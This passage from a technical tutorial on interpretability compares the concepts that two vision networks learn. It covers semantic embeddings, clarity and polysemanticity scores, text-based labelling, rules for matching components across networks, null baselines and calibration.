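ConceptEvo also estimates which changes matter for a given class. It scores each change by the share of the class's images for which a small step toward the neuron's later activation would raise the output for that class. For "bow tie", one neuron's change from responding to orange circles to responding to hands scored 0.92, which makes sense because more than 70% of the bow tie images show a person wearing one. Undoing the quarter of changes with the highest scores reduced accuracy more than undoing a random quarter.

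### Borrowed spaces and written descriptions

SemanticLens takes its image vectors from a pretrained foundation model, so neither compared network defines the space and no training is needed. Dreyer and colleagues use Mobile-CLIP, a compact version of CLIP, for most of their ImageNet work, and DINOv2 to measure how similar whole networks are. However, the result then depends on a third network, which has its own gaps and biases.

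Another approach embeds a description of each component instead of its examples. A language model writes the short description, and a sentence-embedding model turns it into a vector. Researchers first wrote such descriptions for language models, where the concept examples are passages of text and there may be no picture to embed, and now write them for vision models too. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the image encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3, two models that accept both images and text. They had each model describe its own encoder's features, then embedded the descriptions with a sentence model.

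The usual way to describe a feature is to show the model the images that activate it most strongly, here the top five. The description often captures the context of those images instead of the concept the feature responds to. One feature appeared to respond to thin, tangled branches, but from its top images the model described a bird perched among blossoms. Embedding that description would place the feature near the bird features, and it could easily match a real bird feature in another network.

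Ferrando and colleagues also tried a method they call steering, which needs no example images. They gave the model a blank white image, added the feature's direction to the encoder's activations at every position, and asked the model what it saw. They then examined 300 features for which the two methods differed most in how well the description matched the image regions where the feature was active. In InternVL3, when the top images had a heatmap laid over them, 125 of the descriptions based on those images named an animal where steering described a background. When the researchers instead blacked out the regions where the feature was inactive, the number fell to 19. The 300 features were chosen to show a large difference, so the error must be less common overall, but the drop is a good argument for removing irrelevant parts of an image before describing or embedding it.

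Steering alone gave worse descriptions than top images on most measures. In one test, a diffusion model generated images from each description, and the researchers checked how reliably these images activated the feature more than random photographs did. For InternVL3 with heatmaps, steering scored 0.655, top images scored 0.775, and a combination of the two scored 0.833, where 0.5 is chance. Descriptions based on top images were better on most measures when they were similar to the steering description of the same feature. A researcher could use this similarity to decide which components to trust in a comparison.

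However, dropping features with poor descriptions might make their concepts seem to be missing from the network. Ferrando and colleagues kept descriptions for only about 5,000 of the 7,690 active features in one Gemma 3 SAE. Searching those descriptions, they found features that seemed to represent depth and perspective, which an earlier study had reported as unique to DINOv2. They call this finding anecdotal, but it shows how a concept reported as unique to one network can turn up in another when the search method changes.

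Even an accurate description can leave out details that distinguish two features. For example, two features for different kinds of wood grain may both be described as "wood texture", which would give them identical embeddings. Image vectors keep more of this detail, but also more of the irrelevant background.

### What an average hides

A single vector represents a polysemantic component badly. Suppose that 15 of a component's 30 examples show dogs and all have the same unit vector $d$, while the other 15 show car wheels and have the unit vector $w$, at a right angle to $d$. The average is $(d+w)/2$, with length $1/\sqrt2$, and its cosine similarity to each concept is

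$$\frac{1/2}{1/\sqrt2}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx0.71$$

At a threshold of 0.7, this component matches both a pure dog component and a pure wheel component in the other network, but at 0.8 it matches neither, and both concepts may be reported as missing. Its similarity to a component that mixes dogs with a third concept, such as flowers, is only 0.5, even though half of the examples of each show dogs. A less common meaning is even easier to miss. If 20 examples show dogs and 10 show wheels, the similarity to dogs rises to 0.89 and the similarity to wheels falls to 0.45, so the component will probably be mistaken for a dog detector.

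Dreyer and colleagues define two scores that help to find such components. Clarity is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of a component's $n$ example vectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$:

$$I_{\text{clarity}}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(v_i,v_j)$$

In the example with 15 dogs and 15 wheels, each picture has a similarity of 1 to 14 others and 0 to the other 15, so clarity is $14/29$, or about 0.48. We can compute clarity more quickly by scaling the $n$ vectors to length 1 and taking their average, $\bar v$. Clarity then equals $\frac{n}{n-1}\big(\lVert\bar v\rVert^2-\frac1n\big)$, so it depends on the length of $\bar v$, which cosine similarity ignores when it compares two components.

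For the polysemanticity score, a clustering method divides the examples into two groups. With $s_1$ and $s_2$ as the sums of the vectors in each group,

$$I_{\text{poly}}=1-\cos(s_1,s_2)$$

The dog and wheel vectors form two groups at a right angle, so the score is 1. If all the examples had the same vector, the score would be 0.

The clarity and polysemanticity scores are best used together. If 29 examples show dogs and one stray picture shows a wheel, the clustering puts the wheel in its own group and polysemanticity is again 1, although clarity is 0.93 and the average is almost exactly the dog vector. Low clarity also has more than one cause, because a component may respond to an abstract property, such as a silvery surface, that appears on objects with little else in common.

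Both scores agree fairly well with human judgement. In user studies by Dreyer and colleagues, people rated how clear a set of images was or counted the themes in it, and their answers correlated with the computed scores at above 0.74. The researchers first removed participants who did badly on control questions, which probably raised the correlations somewhat. The polysemanticity score predicted whether people saw several themes better than the clarity score did.

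Before matching, a researcher can use these scores to set aside components whose embeddings mean little, but a fixed cut-off risks discarding too many. When Dreyer and colleagues trained a ResNet34 on a subset of ImageNet, its neurons had an average clarity of 0.45 and an average polysemanticity of 0.92 in DINOv2's space, close to the artificial mixture of dogs and wheels. Rejecting every component with a polysemanticity above 0.5 would probably remove most of that network.

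The filter may also remove more components from one network than from the other. Adding a penalty on large activations during training raised the ResNet34's average clarity to 0.60 and lowered its polysemanticity to 0.67. If we dropped all unclear components before comparing the two versions, the one trained without the penalty would lose more of them. Some concepts that both versions represent would then seem unique to the version trained with the penalty. We therefore suggest reporting how many components the filter removed from each network and repeating the comparison without the filter. We could also keep a polysemantic component but embed each group of its examples separately, so that the dogs and the wheels can each match a component in the other network.

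### Searching and labelling with text

With a version of CLIP as the foundation model, a researcher can search both networks for a concept such as "watermark". Dreyer and colleagues insert the word into several templates, such as "an image of a close up of" followed by the concept, and average the resulting text vectors into one vector $\vartheta_t$. They then score each component by

$$a(k,t)=\cos(\vartheta_k,\vartheta_t)-\cos(\vartheta_k,\vartheta_\varnothing)$$

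where $\vartheta_\varnothing$ comes from the same templates with no concept filled in. The subtraction corrects for components that are close to the wording of the template itself. Searching means finding the components with the highest scores for one text. To label a component, the researchers instead compute its scores for a whole list of texts and choose the highest, or no label if even that is too low.

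The subtraction can change the order of the components in a search. In labelling, the subtracted term is the same for every text, so it can't change which label scores highest, only whether that score passes the threshold.

A simple way to compare two networks is to count how many components of each receive a given label. In the last layer of a ResNet50v2, a ResNet50 with a longer training schedule, 146 of 2,048 neurons were labelled "dog" and 31 "bird". Such counts can be misleading. They depend on the threshold, which was 0.025 for this count but 0.01 in another analysis in the same paper. Two networks can also have the same number of "dog" neurons even though one network's respond to snouts and the other's to fur.

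The list of labels matters just as much. In ResNet50v2, three neurons used to recognise oxen scored no higher for any label than for the empty prompt. Inspecting their images showed that they responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, none of which were on the list. If we compared two networks with that list, a difference in any of these concepts would not show up in the counts.

A network can retain a concept even after the neurons labelled with it are removed. Dreyer and colleagues removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the penultimate layer of a VGG16 trained to detect skin cancer, all labelled as artefacts such as rulers, plasters or red skin. Accuracy on lesions other than melanoma still dropped by more than 20% when they tinted the test images red. The remaining neurons must have carried information about red skin, whatever their labels.

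CLIP adds a difficulty of its own, because its image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, correct for this by subtracting the average image vector from all image vectors and centring the text vectors likewise. To see why this helps, write a component's embedding as $m_I+u$ and a text vector as $m_T+w$, where $m_I$ and $m_T$ are the averages for images and text. If we ignore the rescaling to length 1, their similarity is

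$$m_I\cdot m_T+u\cdot m_T+m_I\cdot w+u\cdot w$$

Only $u\cdot w$ reflects how well this component matches this text. Subtracting the empty prompt removes the first two terms but leaves $m_I\cdot w$, which raises the score of any text close to the average image, whichever component we are labelling. Centring the image vectors removes this term too.

The gap doesn't affect a comparison in which all embeddings come from images. But it would be a serious problem if we embedded one network's components in CLIP's space using images and the other's using written descriptions. Even components with the same meaning could then lie far apart, and nearly every concept might look unique to one network.

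Canizales and colleagues also place a vision model's embeddings in CLIP's space without collecting concept examples for each neuron. They fit a linear map that takes the model's embedding of an image as close as possible to CLIP's embedding of the same image. This makes it possible to measure how strongly the whole layer represents a named concept, although it doesn't show which neurons are responsible.

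### Testing the labels with synthetic images

If a label is right, pictures of what it names should activate the component strongly. Dreyer and colleagues tested this with Stable Diffusion, a model that draws images from text. They generated 40 images for each label $t$ and recorded the average activation $a_i(t)$ of neuron $i$. If $L_i$ and $H_i$ are the lowest and highest of these averages over all labels, the label $k$ that a method had chosen for the neuron scored

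$$\frac{a_i(k)-L_i}{H_i-L_i}$$

The score is 1 if no other label activates the neuron more and 0 if none activates it less. A score of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that 75% of labels are correct.

The table compares SemanticLens with two other methods, INVERT and CLIP-Dissect. It gives average scores for 200 neurons in the last feature layer of two networks, with standard errors of about 0.02 for the three methods. INVERT relies on how well a neuron's activations match human annotations of the images, so it needs a large annotated dataset. CLIP-Dissect replaces the human annotators with CLIP, which scores the images against each label, and assigns the neuron the label whose scores best fit its activations. The label sets are Paco (mainly objects and their parts), Broden (which adds textures and colours, among others) and the ImageNet class names.

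| Network | Method | Paco | Broden | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50v2 | SemanticLens | 0.488 | 0.448 | 0.754 |
| | CLIP-Dissect | 0.448 | 0.490 | 0.713 |
| | INVERT | 0.279 | 0.343 | 0.797 |
| | Random labels | 0.129 | 0.086 | 0.055 |
| VGG13 | SemanticLens | 0.534 | 0.393 | 0.583 |
| | CLIP-Dissect | 0.487 | 0.541 | 0.679 |
| | INVERT | 0.437 | 0.474 | 0.682 |
| | Random labels | 0.251 | 0.209 | 0.200 |

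All three methods do far better than random labels, but none is best throughout. INVERT scores highest with the ImageNet classes, probably because every image there has a human label of exactly the right kind. SemanticLens does worst on VGG13 with Broden labels, at 0.393 against 0.541 for CLIP-Dissect. Dreyer and colleagues suspect that VGG neurons have less clear examples, which blur the average. CLIP-Dissect gives different images different weights, which may reduce the noise. Dreyer and colleagues suggest a weighted average for SemanticLens too.

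These differences matter when we compare the two networks. With Broden labels, SemanticLens beats random labels by 0.36 on ResNet50v2 but by only 0.18 on VGG13. If a concept appears among the ResNet's labels but not the VGG's, the VGG may simply have worse labels.

Labels are even less informative in early layers. In the first block of the ResNet50v2, random Broden labels scored 0.505 and SemanticLens scored 0.534. Neurons there respond to simple patterns, and few of the available labels seem to describe these patterns.

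The researchers also varied the settings, averaging over five networks and all three sets of labels. With Mobile-CLIP as the foundation model, SemanticLens scored 0.542, compared with 0.518 for OpenAI's original CLIP and 0.491 for a version trained on LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs. Using the bare label instead of a template lowered the Mobile-CLIP score to 0.497. CLIP-Dissect scored higher overall and varied much less, staying between 0.576 and 0.586 with the same three models. It is a sensible choice if the aim is only to name components, but it does not supply the image-based embeddings that SemanticLens uses for matching without labels.

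The best number of concept examples depended on the network. For ResNets, the scores levelled off at about 20 examples. For VGGs, adding examples made the labels worse when the researchers ranked images by a neuron's maximum activation, and made little difference when they ranked by its average activation. This fits the idea that more examples help only if they show the same thing as the first ones.

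### When the foundation model cannot tell concepts apart

Errors in the foundation model can make a comparison overstate or understate how much two networks share. If the model gives two concepts nearly the same vector, components that represent different things look shared. If it is sensitive to something irrelevant, such as the lighting or style of a photograph, components with the same meaning can look unique to one network.

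Foundation models can judge some kinds of similarity very well. Dreyer and colleagues showed people three sets of images, two taken from the top 20 images of one neuron and one from another neuron, and asked which set was the odd one out. People were right 85.6% of the time. Picking the set left over after pairing the two with the most similar foundation-model embeddings was right more than 97% of the time. However, the two neurons were chosen at random, so most of these tasks would have been as easy as telling dogs from cars. Comparing two good classifiers often depends on much finer distinctions, such as the fur of two similar breeds, and the study provides little evidence about how well foundation models make those distinctions.

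Two components correctly judged to be close in meaning may still serve different functions in a network. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of the stripes of a zebra and of a striped boarfish, which may play very different parts in a network that has to distinguish the two animals.

Specialist images need a foundation model trained on images of that kind. For skin lesions, Dreyer and colleagues used WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on such images, and could then find neurons for medical signs such as a blue-white veil. A general model may place all close-up photographs of skin near one another, which would make two skin-cancer networks seem to share almost everything. If no suitable model exists, Dreyer and colleagues suggest using the network under study, but warn that its space may be less well organised. In a comparison of two networks, this has the same problem as ConceptEvo,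 because one of the two defines what counts as similar.

The simplest safeguard is to repeat the comparison with a second foundation model. The concept examples stay the same, so only the embeddings need recomputing. CLIP and DINOv2 make a good pair because CLIP learned from captioned images and DINOv2 from images alone. Their cosine similarities aren't on the same scale, and unrelated images may not have a similarity near zero in either space. Brzozowski and Chung, for example, report an average similarity of 0.30 between DINOv2's cluster centres. Each model therefore needs its own threshold, and it is safer to check whether a component gets the same counterpart in both spaces than to compare the raw similarities.

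A component with a counterpart in both CLIP's space and DINOv2's is a much better candidate for a shared concept than a component with a counterpart in only one. If two components match only in CLIP's space, they may respond to things that share a name but look different. A match only in DINOv2's space suggests things that look alike but have different names. In either case, looking at the concept examples will usually help more than adjusting the threshold. Agreement between the two models doesn't rule out errors in the examples, because both models receive the same crops. If most of the crops for a branch component also contain a bird, both models may place it among the components for birds.

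## Matching components and scoring the overlap

Once the components of both networks have positions in one semantic space, a researcher can look up each component's closest counterpart. Dreyer and colleagues summarise these closest matches as directed set similarity. If $\mathcal V_M$ and $\mathcal V_N$ are the sets of semantic embeddings for networks M and N, the score from M to N is

$$S_{M\to N}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal V_M|}\sum_{\vartheta\in\mathcal V_M}\;\max_{\vartheta'\in\mathcal V_N}\cos(\vartheta,\vartheta')$$

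For each component of M, we take its highest cosine with any component of N, then average these values over all of M's components. A high score means that N has similar components for most of what M responds to. The reverse may not hold, so we compute the score from N to M separately.

Suppose the embeddings are unit vectors in a plane. M has three components, at 0°, 40° and 90°, and N has two, at 10° and 50°. The cosines are:

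| | N at 10° | N at 50° |
|---|---|---|
| M at 0° | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| M at 40° | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| M at 90° | 0.17 | 0.77 |

The score from M to N is 0.91, the average of the highest values in the three rows. The score from N to M is 0.98, the average of the highest values in the two columns. With a threshold of 0.9, M's component at 90° is unique to M, and N has no unique components. The average alone is not enough to identify M's unique component, because M would also score 0.91 if all three of its components had mediocre counterparts.

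### What all the embeddings have in common

Now give all five vectors the same extra component, of length 1.5 and at right angles to the plane. In a real semantic space, this could be whatever all photographs have in common. It adds $1.5^2=2.25$ to every dot product and every squared length, so a pair that had cosine $c$ now has

$$\frac{c+2.25}{3.25}$$

The best cosine of M's component at 90° rises from 0.77 to 0.93, so it now counts as shared, although the differences between the components haven't changed. Even two vectors at right angles in the plane now have a cosine of 0.69. Pairs up to 48° apart in the plane now pass a threshold of 0.9, compared with 26° before. A raw threshold therefore means little unless we know how similar unrelated components are in the same space.

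The usual remedy is to center the embeddings by subtracting an average vector from each one, as Canizales and colleagues do with CLIP's vectors. Dreyer and colleagues' formula for set similarity does not include this correction.

Centering the five vectors in the example removes the extra component, but it also subtracts their average within the plane, which points at about 37°. M's component at 40° lies so close to this average that almost nothing of it remains, and its best cosine falls to 0.73. The best cosine for the component at 90° falls to 0.69, and only the one at 0° stays high, at 0.98. With the old threshold of 0.9, M would now have two unique components, so we have to choose the threshold again after centering. We should also distrust the results for components near the average.

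Subtracting each network's own average embedding could hide a real difference between the networks, such as a general lean towards animals in one of them. Subtracting the average embedding of many random crops from the probe dataset is probably better, because that average doesn't depend on which networks we compare.

### Rules for choosing partners

Directed set similarity uses the nearest-neighbour rule, under which any number of components can share a partner. Other rules restrict this. The table compares four rules on the original example in the plane and on a case where M and N each have 1,000 components, but M has 100 dog neurons and N has one.

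| Rule | M's component at 90° | 100 dog neurons facing one |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | goes to 50°, with cosine 0.77 | all 100 get the same partner |
| Mutual nearest neighbour | no partner | one gets a partner, 99 don't |
| One-to-one assignment | no partner, because N has only two components | one gets the dog neuron, 99 get unrelated partners |
| Soft matching | all its weight goes to 50° | same as one-to-one |

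Under the nearest-neighbour rule, a concept counts once for every neuron that responds to it. Suppose M has 100 dog neurons whose best matches in N have a cosine of 0.95, and ten neurons for other concepts whose best matches have a cosine of 0.3. The score from M to N is 0.89, but it drops to 0.36 if we merge the dog neurons into one component. Having this many dog neurons is realistic, since the last layer of ResNet50v2 has 146.

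Dreyer and colleagues measure this kind of repetition with a redundancy score. They take each component's highest cosine with any *other* component of the same network, then average these values over the network. In the example in the plane, M's redundancy is 0.72. It is useful to compare this score with the score from M to N. If M's dog neurons are closer to each other than to anything in N, N may have the general theme without the finer distinctions. We could also cluster each network's embeddings and match the clusters, though the number of clusters would affect the result.

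The mutual nearest-neighbour rule accepts a pair only if each component is the other's closest match. The Rosetta Neurons method applies this rule to activations. The rule needs no threshold, and adding the same constant to all similarities doesn't change its result. But when one network has several similar neurons for a concept, most of them go unmatched, so a missing partner is weak evidence that the other network lacks the concept.

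Mutual matches are also surprisingly common by chance. If all the similarities between $n$ and $m$ components were independent random numbers, the expected number of mutual pairs would be

$$\frac{nm}{n+m-1}$$

If similarities were random and independent, two networks with 1,000 components each would have about 500 mutual matches by chance, so half of each network would have a "counterpart". Real similarities aren't independent, and a few components are often closest to many others, which lowers the number of chance matches. The untrained networks that Dravid and colleagues tested gave very few mutual matches. Each comparison therefore needs its own measurement of the chance level.

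One-to-one assignment chooses all the pairs together to maximize their total similarity. In *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020) used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such problems, to match neurons by the correlations between their activations. They did this to align two networks before searching for a path between their weights along which performance stays good. For networks trained on CIFAR100, a set of small images in 100 classes, they got the same alignment from 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 images. The algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of components in each network, so matching two SAEs with 131,072 features each takes about 260,000 times as long as matching two layers with 2,048 neurons each.

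When the two networks have the same number of components, this rule gives every component a partner, even if the match is poor. Otherwise, some components of the wider network are left unmatched. For example, if M has 2,048 components and N has 512, at least three quarters of M's components will lack a partner, whatever the two networks have learned. The same limit applies to matching by mutual nearest neighbours.

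### Soft matching

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, extended one-to-one assignment to networks of different sizes. They compare it to moving goods between warehouses. Each of M's $n_M$ components holds $1/n_M$ of the total weight, and each of N's $n_N$ components has to receive $1/n_N$. A component may split its weight among several partners. The score is the highest average similarity that any such plan can reach:

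$$s=\max_{P\ge0}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\cos(\vartheta_i,\vartheta'_j),\qquad \sum_jP_{ij}=\frac1{n_M},\quad \sum_iP_{ij}=\frac1{n_N}$$

This is a form of optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. Khosla and Williams apply it to activations, but it works with any table of similarities. For networks of equal size, the best plan is a one-to-one assignment. The score is the same in both directions, and the matching distance obeys the triangle inequality, so if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C.

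In the plane example, each component of M holds a third of the weight, and each component of N must receive half. M's component at 90° sends all its weight to 50°, which leaves too little room there for M's component at 40°. That component must therefore send half its weight to 10°, even though the component at 50° is a nearly perfect match. The score is 0.89. The rule accounts for all the weight, but a concept without a counterpart can push another component away from its best match.

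Khosla and Williams use an example of three networks to argue for soft matching. X and Y have three neurons each and nothing in common, while Z has six neurons that copy all of X's and all of Y's. Under nearest-neighbour matching, X and Y score zero with each other, but the scores from X to Z and from Y to Z are perfect, which might suggest that X and Y are alike. More generally, this method tends to make a wide layer look similar to everything. Soft matching gives X and Y each a score of 0.5 with Z.

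This is a good argument against measuring similarity with only one directed score. But the perfect score from X to Z is correct if we want to know whether Z contains everything in X. The score from Z to X is 0.5, so the two directed scores together show that X is part of Z. The single soft score does not show this.

The choice of rule can affect a study's conclusions. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with brain scans of three visual pathways. Predicting the brain responses by linear regression produced similar rankings for all of them. Soft matching favoured the ventral pathway, which is associated with recognising objects, and for that pathway it rated convolutional networks above transformers.

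Partial optimal transport doesn't require every component to be matched. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that it leaves a prescribed amount of the weight unmoved, so outliers don't force misleading matches. If we match only two thirds of the weight in the example, the component at 90° stays unmatched and the other two keep their best matches. But we chose in advance to leave a third of M unmatched, so we can't report that fraction as a finding about the networks.

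### Matching groups of neurons

All these rules miss a concept that one network represents with a single neuron and the other spreads over several. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, therefore matched groups of neurons by their activations. The span of a group is the set of all weighted sums of its neurons' activation vectors, which is what the next layer can compute from that group before applying its own nonlinearity. Two groups $X$ and $Y$ match with tolerance $\epsilon$ if every neuron in each group lies close to the span of the other:

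$$\mathrm{dist}(z_x,\mathrm{span}(Y))\le\epsilon\lVert z_x\rVert\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{dist}(z_y,\mathrm{span}(X))\le\epsilon\lVert z_y\rVert$$

The algorithm finds the largest match by starting with all the neurons in both layers and repeatedly removing any neuron that lies too far from the span of the other network's remaining neurons. It stops when no neuron needs to be removed. The overlap score is the share of neurons that remain. Wang and colleagues also break matches down into "simple" matches, which are not unions of smaller ones. Many simple matches between single neurons would mean that the networks agree neuron by neuron.

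They trained networks of the same design from different starting weights and found very little overlap in most convolutional layers, and almost none in deep networks. Layers near the output sometimes matched well, which they attribute to both networks giving the right answers, and layers near the input matched because their filters are simple. Even there, they found few small simple matches. They left open whether the networks really differ this much or the measure is poor.

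Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, argues that the measure is at fault. The paper's example is meant to show two small networks that both output zero for both inputs but have no match in the hidden layer. The arithmetic is wrong, because the second network outputs (1, 1) for one input and (−1, −1) for the other. Johnson also argues that two hidden layers are structurally alike if their spans have the same dimension, but almost any two layers of equal width would meet that standard.

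A corrected example shows that the main objection still holds. Networks A and B each receive two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and output them unchanged. A's four hidden neurons apply ReLU to $x_1$, $-x_1$, $x_2$ and $-x_2$. B's apply it to $x_1+x_2$, $x_1-x_2$ and the negatives of both. Each network can rebuild $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly from its hidden neurons. But B rotates the axes by 45° before applying ReLU, so no weighted sum of B's neurons equals any one of A's.

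If the two inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and equal variance, every neuron's distance from the other network's span is about 0.32 times its own length. The algorithm therefore removes all eight neurons at $\epsilon=0.3$, giving an overlap of 0, but removes none at $\epsilon=0.35$, giving an overlap of 1. Two networks that compute exactly the same function can thus have near-zero overlap, and a small change in tolerance can reverse the result.

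Subspace matching doesn't suit semantic embeddings. N's two vectors span the plane, so M's component at 90° would match perfectly as part of a group. Likewise, any 512 linearly independent embeddings span a 512-dimensional semantic space.

### Matching through a hierarchy of concepts

*CAN* (Li, Jeong and colleagues, 2024), short for concept-aligned neurons, is an interactive tool that compares two networks by matching their neurons by name and arranging the names in a hierarchy. It takes a list of words and adds their broader categories from WordNet, a dictionary that records, for example, that a husky is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal. CLIP-Dissect then scores every neuron against every word. For each concept, CAN shows the fraction of each network's neurons that score above 0.16, a cut-off that came from a user study of CLIP-Dissect.

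In the dog case, this method shows that both networks have the concept but that 10% of M's neurons respond to it and only 0.1% of N's, rather than leaving 99 neurons without a counterpart. Using fractions avoids giving wide layers an automatic advantage, but it assumes that a wider network should have proportionally more neurons for each concept. If two networks each have one watermark neuron, and one network is four times as wide, the wider one seems to cover watermarks only a quarter as well.

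Whether two networks share a concept depends on how finely the hierarchy divides concepts. In one comparison, one ResNet-50 was trained on 550 classes of artificial objects and another on 450 classes of natural ones. Both had neurons that responded to underwater scenes, and CAN placed these neurons close together. Under a broad label such as "underwater", the networks would count as sharing the concept. More specific labels distinguish one network's neurons, which responded to snorkels and oxygen masks, from the other's, which responded to anemone fish and sea slugs.

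The fixed cut-off is a weakness. CAN showed that a vision transformer had lower coverage of most concepts than a ResNet-50, though a comparable fraction of its neurons responded to living things. The lower coverage may be real, or the transformer's neurons may simply score lower on CLIP-Dissect's scale. Li and colleagues recommend calibrating the cut-off over several models, but didn't do so.

### More candidates, better matches

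The best match among many random candidates usually scores higher than the best among a few. In the two-dimensional example, matching M to N gives each component two candidates, and matching N to M gives each three. If the directions were random, the expected best cosine would be $4/\pi^2$, or 0.41, with two candidates and $6/\pi^2$, or 0.61, with three. The observed scores of 0.91 and 0.98 are well above chance, but part of the gap between them comes from the extra candidate.

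The effect is smaller in spaces with many dimensions. For random directions in 512 dimensions, the expected best cosine is about 0.13 with 512 candidates and 0.15 with 2,048. But real embeddings vary mostly along far fewer directions. With 20 dimensions, the two values are roughly 0.63 and 0.69, a large enough gap to affect a ranking of networks.

Dreyer and colleagues report that ResNets of similar size align better. For instance, ResNet101 aligns better with ResNet50 than with ResNet34. Differences in width could explain part of this result. The last feature layer has 2,048 channels in ResNet50 and 512 in ResNet34, so each ResNet101 component has four times as many candidate matches in ResNet50. The finding may well be true, but testing it requires a correction for width.

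A simple correction is to draw 512 of the 2,048 components at random, compute the score, and average over many draws. In Khosla and Williams's example, drawing three of Z's six neurons lowers the X-to-Z score from 1 to an average of 0.5. But in the ResNet case, a concept with only one neuron will be missing from three quarters of the draws. Equal-sized samples therefore suit comparisons of overall scores, while a search for unique concepts should use all the components.

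### Null baselines

One way to obtain a null baseline is to replace one network with an untrained copy. Components in a network with random weights also have concept examples, and their embeddings may resemble a trained network's because some respond to bright or green images. This baseline includes any similarity that comes from the architecture and the probe dataset.

Another option is to shuffle the correspondence between the two networks' inputs. For a method that compares activations, we reorder the rows of one network's activation matrix, so that its response to a picture of a dog lines up with the other network's response to a picture of a bridge. This doesn't work on semantic embeddings that have already been computed, because reordering them doesn't change the highest cosines. Instead, we have to reassign each component's activations to random images before selecting its concept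 examples.

This earlier shuffle gives a surprising result if we don't centre the embeddings. Suppose the average cosine between two random images is 0.3. If we give two components 30 random images each, the expected cosine between their averages is approximately

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7/30}\approx0.93$$

Averaging cancels the differences between images and leaves what they have in common. Two components that respond to nothing in particular could therefore pass a threshold of 0.9 more easily than two that respond to slightly different breeds of dog. Centering on the average of random images removes most of this false agreement.

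A baseline can also be used to set the threshold, but a lenient threshold still produces many false matches. If only 5% of components reach the threshold by chance, about 102 of 2,048 components will seem shared even when the two networks have none in common.

A score above the shuffled baseline shows only that the networks have something in common, perhaps no more than a response to brightness. An untrained network is usually a harder baseline to beat. Comparing M with a second copy trained from different starting weights shows how high the score can realistically get.

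### How calibration changed a claim about convergence

The best evidence that null baselines matter comes from research on whole layers. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge, even between image models and text models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that two technical effects had inflated much of the evidence for this convergence.

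Width and depth can both raise similarity scores between unrelated models. If two unrelated layers each have $d$ independent neurons of equal variance and we use $n$ inputs, their linear CKA is about $d/(n+d)$, not zero. In the comparisons by Gröger and colleagues, the ratio of neurons to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, for which this formula gives 0.16 and 0.89. Real neurons are correlated, so the true baselines differ, but wider models can still score higher without being more similar. Depth matters because studies often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models supply more pairs of layers, so their highest score tends to be larger by chance.

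Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs many times (200 in their tests on artificial data) and recompute the score each time. With $\tau$ as the 95th percentile of these scores together with the observed score $s$, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\Big(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\Big)$$

With a threshold of 0.5, calibration turns a raw score of 0.6 into 0.2 and leaves a perfect score at 1. If a study reports the highest score over all pairs of layers, it must apply the same new order to every layer in each shuffle and record the highest score from that shuffle. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still favours deep models.

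They applied this to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 images with captions. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one layer fits another after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. But the correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of whether the models agree on each input's ten nearest neighbours. Chance level for this measure is only $10/1023$, or about 0.01, whatever the width. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement of the inputs.

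*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the emphasis on close neighbours. Unlike CKA, the nearest-neighbour measure looks only at small neighbourhoods and ignores exact distances. To separate these two differences, the paper connects all the inputs in each model with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins every point, and counts how many links the two trees share. This measure covers the whole dataset but also ignores exact distances, and it still rose with capability after calibration.

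When You and colleagues also required the models to agree on the lengths of the shared links, the trend weakened for both neighbours and trees. Some of their settings are very demanding, though. At the one they call moderate, a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to less than a ten-thousandth, so it isn't surprising that little agreement remains.

These studies match inputs, not components, so their numbers don't apply directly here. They do suggest that nearest neighbors are more reproducible than exact similarities, which is a reason to check any match above a threshold with a rule based on ranks. Shuffling assumes that inputs are interchangeable, but patches cut from the same photograph are not. The shuffle should keep patches from one photograph together, or the baseline will probably be too low.

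### Choosing the layers

So far we have assumed that we know which two layers to compare. The usual approach is to compare each layer of one network with every layer of the other and keep its best match. Several layers in the first network may then match the same layer in the second, leaving others in the second unmatched, and the result can change if we swap the two networks.

In *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, Shah and Khosla (2025) use soft matching twice. They first match the neurons in every pair of layers, one from each network, and measure the mismatch that remains. They then match the layers themselves to minimize the total mismatch, with every layer's full weight assigned. If one network has twice as many layers, each layer of the shallower one can spread its weight over two or more layers of the deeper one.

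The method was tested on language models from the Llama and Qwen families, using 2,552 text prompts. The test measured how well one network's activations predicted the other's on held-out prompts. For the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models, the correlation was 0.558, compared with 0.505 for choosing the best layer each time. The method also matched early layers with early layers and late layers with late layers, although it uses no information about layer order.

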